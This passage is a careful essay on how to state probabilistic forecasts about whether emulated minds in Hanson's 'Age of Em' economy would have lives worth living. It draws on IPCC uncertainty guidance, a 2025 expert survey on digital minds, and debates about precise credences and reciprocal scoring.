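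Someone who remains unsure which axiology is right could average them, weighted by credence, but Greaves and Ord show that in large populations this tends to favour the total view even when our credence in it is low. Suppose our credence is 0.05 in the total view and 0.95 in the view that only average welfare matters. We can put the two views on a common scale by assuming that raising the welfare of all eight billion humans by one is equally valuable on both. If those humans are at +10 and we add a trillion emulations at +1, the credence-weighted gain on the total view is 50 billion and the credence-weighted loss on the average view is about 68 billion. With ten trillion emulations, the gain is 500 billion but the loss is still about 68 billion, because the average can never fall below +1.

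Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see this result as an objection to averaging by credence. The result also holds in the opposite direction. If each emulation had a welfare of −1, the total view's case against creating them would grow stronger as their number increased. But the values assigned by critical-level views also grow with the population, so they keep pace with those of the total view. Someone who divides their credence equally between the total view and a critical level of 3, measured in the same units, should in effect use a critical level of 1.5. Each emulation at +1 then counts as a loss of 0.5, however many there are.

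## How to state the uncertainty

When Hanson wrote of "trillions of ems with lives worth living", he didn't say whether an hour-long spur counted as one of the trillions, what test of welfare he had in mind or how sure he was. That is normal in a forum comment, but a government might one day use a forecast like this to decide whether to allow mass copying, and officials would need to know all three.

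### What to write down

A forecaster can cover them in six steps:

1. State the conditions, and the probability that they will hold.
2. Give the size of the population as a range, with its unit.
3. Name each test of welfare, and give a probability under each.
4. Say how good the evidence for each probability is.
5. Report the share of very bad lives as well as the average.
6. Say what would change the estimate.

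The conditions are that emulations exist and work in a competitive, lightly regulated economy. Hanson says his book assumes cheap emulations and then applies standard research findings. He chose the other details because they were likely or kept the analysis simple. An assumption that simplifies the analysis can still be improbable, so the conditions need their own probability.

Combining that probability with the others can mislead people. On the earlier figures, there is a 2.4 per cent chance that a population on Hanson's scale will exist and have lives worth living. This figure is low mainly because of doubt about whether the population will ever exist, but most readers would take it for pessimism about the quality of the lives.

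A forecaster should give the size of the population as a range of subjective years per calendar year and say how likely the true figure is to fall inside it. Without that probability, readers can't tell whether "between a billion and a trillion" has a 50 per cent chance of being right or a 99 per cent chance.

Under each test of welfare, there are three possibilities to report: the lives are worth living, they are worse than a life with no welfare, or they have no welfare. Reporting only one can sway the reader. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) points out that a 10 per cent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and advises scientists to consider reporting both.

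A small share of very bad lives can outweigh all the others. In the earlier example, stolen copies make total welfare negative once they exceed about 3.2 per cent of lives. If there is a one in five chance that they exceed that share, regardless of what the typical life is like, then the 0.48 chance that the typical life is good must be multiplied by 0.8. This gives a chance of about 0.38 that the typical life is good and total welfare is positive.

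Finally, the forecaster should say in advance which findings would change the estimate and by how much. Suppose researchers developed a measure of pleasure that did not rely on choices, and found signs that emulated workers enjoyed most of their hours. The probability that the lives were worth living on a hedonic account could then rise from 0.48 towards 0.8, but no further if the forecaster's credence that emulations feel anything was still 0.8. The finding would not raise that credence, because an emulation that felt nothing would show the same signs of enjoyment.

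### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, usefully separates how probable something is from how much anyone knows about it. In the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, likelihood is a probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 per cent, and "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent. Confidence, which isn't a probability, runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree.

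The table applies the guidance's terms for evidence and agreement to emulations. The probabilities are illustrative, and every row after the first assumes that a population on Hanson's scale exists.

| Claim | Probability | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A population on Hanson's scale will exist | 0.05 | Limited | Low |
| Most emulations will work long hours | 0.9 | Medium | Medium |
| Emulations will feel something | 0.8 | Limited | Low |
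| The typical life will be worth living on a hedonic account | 0.5 | Limited | Low |
| The typical life will be worth living on a preference account | 0.75 | Limited | Medium |

There is more agreement about the last row than the one above it because even critics such as Armstrong expect competition to favour people who love life. These critics disagree with Hanson about whether those people would be happy.

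An IPCC author who followed the guidance strictly would leave out most of these probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. When scientists understand something poorly or cannot measure it, authors should just describe the evidence and the level of agreement. If the quantity could be positive or negative, they should also explain what would determine its sign. For emulations, an author would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and add that the lives might be good if contented workers produced the most, and bad if anxious ones did.

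That is a sensible rule for a body whose readers take its probabilities as scientific findings. A single forecaster can reasonably give a credence on weaker evidence, as long as they say it is a personal judgement. But they should still follow the guidance not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A bare figure of 0.5 can cause the same confusion, so the forecaster should always state the quality of the evidence next to it. There is also evidence that people interpret words such as "likely" differently when the consequences are large, so a forecast about a trillion lives should give numbers.

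### Hanson's 30 per cent and 10 per cent

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects at least 30 per cent of future situations to be "usefully informed by my analysis" if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent unconditionally. In 2017 Hanson called the book unusually clear about its uncertainty for a work of futurism, because it gives overall probabilities early on and qualifies particular forecasts throughout.

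He is right to give separate figures with and without his assumptions. Together they also suggest how probable he thinks the assumptions are. Let a be the probability that they hold, and u the share of situations that his analysis would usefully inform if they failed. If we treat his minimum figures as best guesses,

0.10 = 0.30a + u(1 − a).

If the analysis would be useless without the assumptions, Hanson's two figures imply a one in three chance that the assumptions hold. If it would still inform 5 per cent of situations when they fail, the implied chance is 20 per cent. Someone who gives the assumptions only a 5 per cent chance of holding can accept both figures only if the analysis would usefully inform about 9 per cent of situations when they fail.

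Neither figure is a credence that emulated lives would be worth living, and Hanson did not claim otherwise. An analysis could still be useful if it was right about wages and the size of cities but wrong about how workers feel. Someone could therefore accept the 30 per cent and have any credence about welfare.

We also can't judge from the figures how far to trust any particular detail. Alexander thought Hanson was not explicitly overconfident, but found it odd that he forecast so much, including two pages on how people might swear. If twenty details were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, there would be only a 12 per cent chance that all of them were right. Hanson's details are not independent, however. Caplan argued on Econlib that everything depends on which people get emulated. He thought that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated the copies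 as slaves, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

Hanson himself thinks people consistently give overconfident estimates about things that are abstract and far away, according to a summary of his views on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group.

### The 2025 survey of experts

The closest thing to expert forecasts of emulated welfare is a survey about other kinds of digital mind. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

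Participants rated the collective welfare of all the digital minds that would exist ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 people who answered had a median rating of 5.0 and a mean of 4.4, and 20 per cent of them expected collective welfare to be negative.

Participants were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system built by machine learning, not an emulation, and that it would be created no later than 2040. Some of the reasons they gave also apply to emulations, such as the risk that owners would mistreat minds they regarded as tools, or the hope that happy minds would work better. But one reason for pessimism, that training an AI system might involve intense suffering, does not apply, because an emulation gets its abilities from a person who has already learned them. One reason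 for optimism, that developers might design a system so that success at its task felt good, also does not apply to an unaltered emulation, which would start with human pleasures and pains. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine learning to produce the first digital minds.

The 20 per cent is the share of respondents, about ten people, who expected a negative result, not the probability of one. Every respondent could have thought there was a 40 per cent chance of negative welfare and still have answered 5. Caviola and Saad defined digital minds as capable of experience, so the answers don't cover the possibility that such systems feel nothing. The question was about collective welfare, so someone who expected many miserable minds and a few ecstatic ones could have given a positive answer.

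The result is only mildly positive, even as evidence about AI systems. With 52 answers and a standard deviation of 1.5, a 95 per cent interval for the mean would run from about 4.0 to 4.8 if the respondents were a random sample, but they were not. Caviola and Saad say that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, and most participants had some connection to communities such as effective altruism or AI safety.

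A forecaster of emulated welfare should therefore not put 5.0 or 20 per cent into a calculation. The survey is more useful as a starting point for a better one. Caviola and Saad suggest that future surveys could ask about conscious emulations specifically and let people answer with ranges. Such a survey could describe Hanson's economy and ask for the probability that a typical worker's pleasant experience would outweigh the unpleasant, and then for the probability that the worker would prefer its life to one with no welfare. Experts who meet to discuss their answers should write them down beforehand, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn.

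### One number, a range or no estimate

Some people would object to giving any probability on this subject. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, points out that insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has comparable cases for existential risk from AI. Emulated lives raise a similar problem. Guatemalan farmers, British office workers and slaves all resemble emulated workers in some respects, and the estimate depends on which group the forecaster starts from.

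The main argument for giving a number anyway is that people will have to act. A government that refuses to estimate emulated welfare must still allow mass copying or forbid it. Officials who ignore these lives because they can't measure them are in effect estimating their value at exactly zero. A number is also easier to criticise than a remark that the question is difficult.

Some philosophers go further and argue that credences should be precise. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the probability of emulated lives being worth living is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.75, and someone offers these two bets:

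- Bet A wins $15 if the lives are worth living and loses $10 if they are not.
- Bet B wins $15 if they are not worth living and loses $10 if they are.

At a credence of p, the expected value in dollars is 25p − 10 for Bet A and 15 − 25p for Bet B. Bet A is worth −$5 at the bottom of the forecaster's range, and Bet B is worth −$3.75 at the top. The forecaster could therefore turn down each bet, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a precise credence would always want at least one of them. Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person who knows about both bets will consider them together and take both.

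One argument for ranges is that the evidence does not single out one number. Two sets of reasonable-looking inputs gave 0.48 and 0.55 for the hedonic account, and we have no reason to think either is more accurate. A single number can also hide how little evidence lies behind it. If we treat every possible bias of an untested coin as equally likely, we should give it a 0.5 chance of landing heads, the same as a coin that has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses. But if each coin then lands heads in eight of its next ten tosses, our estimate should hardly change for the well-tested coin and should rise to 0.75 for the other. A defender of precise credences can accept this and still give a single number, along with how easily new evidence would move it.

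If every input in the earlier sensitivity analysis can take its worst or best value at the same time, the probability that average welfare is above neutral ranges from below 0.01 to 0.95. A range that wide is almost useless. Narrowing it means judging some combinations of inputs too unlikely to include, which is the same sort of judgement that giving a range was meant to avoid.

People who find all of this arbitrary could suspend judgement about whether the lives would be good, and decide about copying on other grounds, such as consent or a prohibition on slavery. They could still be confident that theft and torture make lives worse, and so support keeping emulations' files secure. But if those other grounds didn't settle whether to allow a trillion emulations or none, these people would have no answer.

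A forecaster should give a central estimate with a range, and explain where the range comes from. Readers can then use the central estimate in calculations, or see how much it depends on the inputs if they distrust it. For the hedonic account, the central estimate is 0.5, and changing one input at a time gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.75. The forecaster should report 0.5 rather than 0.48, because nothing supports the second digit.

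### Checking a forecast that nobody can score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

We will probably never be able to score a forecast about emulated lives. If its conditions have a 5 per cent chance of holding, there is a 95 per cent chance that there will be nothing to observe. If emulations arrive, people may still disagree about whether they feel anything and where the neutral level is. Even if everyone agreed, a trillion lives under the same conditions would provide only one test of a forecast of their average welfare.

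Past forecasts give some guidance about technology. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander quotes Hanson's evidence that long-range forecasting can work, including a collection of a thousand technology forecasts that were better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead, and a 1967 book that was 80 per cent correct about computing and communication. Alexander replies that most of these were simple estimates over a few decades. The only project he finds remotely comparable in scope to Hanson's is a list of 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900, and he counts eight of them as at least somewhat correct. Hanson's examples are about things like machines and population, so they show little about how well anyone can forecast whether lives will be good.

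Caplan tried another sort of check in *Hanson's Predictions*, a post on his blog Bet On It. Hanson had challenged him to pick five pages of *The Age of Em* at random, and Caplan went through them claim by claim. He wasn't sure how to score the result, but was inclined to lower his estimate from 90 per cent wrong to 80 per cent. Since no emulations exist, he was comparing the claims with his own expectations. Many of his objections assume that emulations are robot-like, which shows how much of the book depends on that dispute. He also marked several claims as very vague but acceptable, though claims that vague could hardly turn out to be wrong.

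Researchers have looked for ways to reward accurate forecasts when outcomes are far off. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes testing forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements as well as on ordinary questions. It concentrates on reciprocal scoring, in which several teams each try to guess what the others will say (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*). If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

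In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a standard scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

It is unclear whether this would carry over to emulated welfare, where forecasters might all make the same mistake and never find out. A forecaster whose credence is 0.2, but who expects the others to say 0.6, gets the best score by answering 0.6. The group might then converge on its most popular account of welfare. It would be safer to ask each forecaster for their own credence and, separately, for their guess about the others' answers.

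Experts may not know one another's views very well. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the AI research and policy group's median probability of digital minds by 2040 was 50 per cent, but its members guessed on average that it would be 32 per cent. The seven professional forecasters' median was 15 per cent, and they guessed 30 per cent. Caviola and Saad add that people who guess well may simply know who else is taking part.

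Forecasters can also make predictions about the next few years and see how they do. Caviola and Saad suggest asking, for example, whether the rights of digital minds will become a political issue within two years. These questions would be more relevant to emulations:

| Question for the next few years | Part of the forecast it would test |
|---|---|
| Will anyone scan a trained animal's brain and produce an emulation that remembers its training? | Whether emulations could keep people's skills |
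| Will chips go on becoming about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year? | How many emulations could run |
| Will AI systems take over most of the work that emulations would do? | Whether employers would want copies |
| Will a large survey find that people place the neutral point near 2 when asked about death and near 5 when asked about feelings? | How much the choice of neutral level matters |
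| Will a measure of pleasure that doesn't rely on choices match what people report about ordinary hours at work? | Whether researchers could test the hedonic estimate |

These questions can show that a forecaster is poor at estimating the conditions or the numbers. But they could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about whether emulated lives would be good.

### Rewriting Hanson's claim

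An overconfident version of the claim would be:

> There will be trillions of emulated people, and their lives will be worth living because they will want to live and will work in beautiful surroundings.

This leaves out the conditions and the unit. It also relies on emulated people's wish to live, which competition would select for whether or not their lives were good.

An empty version would be:

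> There could be very many emulated people or none, and nobody can say whether their lives would be worth living.

No outcome could show this statement to be wrong, and it ignores things we do know, such as how much the answer depends on which theory of welfare we use.

A defensible version would look like the following, though another forecaster might choose different numbers.

> There is about a 5 per cent chance that emulations will ever live through at least a billion subjective years in one calendar year, in a competitive and lightly regulated economy. If they do, there is a 90 per cent chance that the peak will be below a trillion subjective years per calendar year. Many instances may last only an hour, and I count each as part of the life of the emulation it was copied from. On a hedonic account, the chance that the typical life is worth living is about 50 per cent, with a range of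 20 to 75 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is worse than a life with no welfare, and a 20 per cent chance that emulations feel nothing. On a preference account, the chance that it is worth living is about 75 per cent, with a range of 55 to 85 per cent. The ranges come from changing one input at a time. Perhaps 1 per cent of subjective years would belong to stolen or abused copies, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 3 per cent, and that could make total welfare negative even if most lives were good. These are personal judgements based on limited evidence, and experts disagree about most of them. I would raise the hedonic estimate if a measure of pleasure that did not rely on choices showed that emulated workers enjoyed most of their hours, and lower it if owners began to set workers' moods purely for output.

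Hanson's "trillions" is at or above the top of this range, and far above it if the emulations run at a thousand times human speed.

Readers who disagree with one of the numbers can replace it and recalculate the result. For a reader who is certain that emulations would feel nothing, the chance that their lives are worth living falls to zero on the hedonic account. With the credences used earlier, it falls only to about 0.43 on the preference account, because wishes might count even without feeling.
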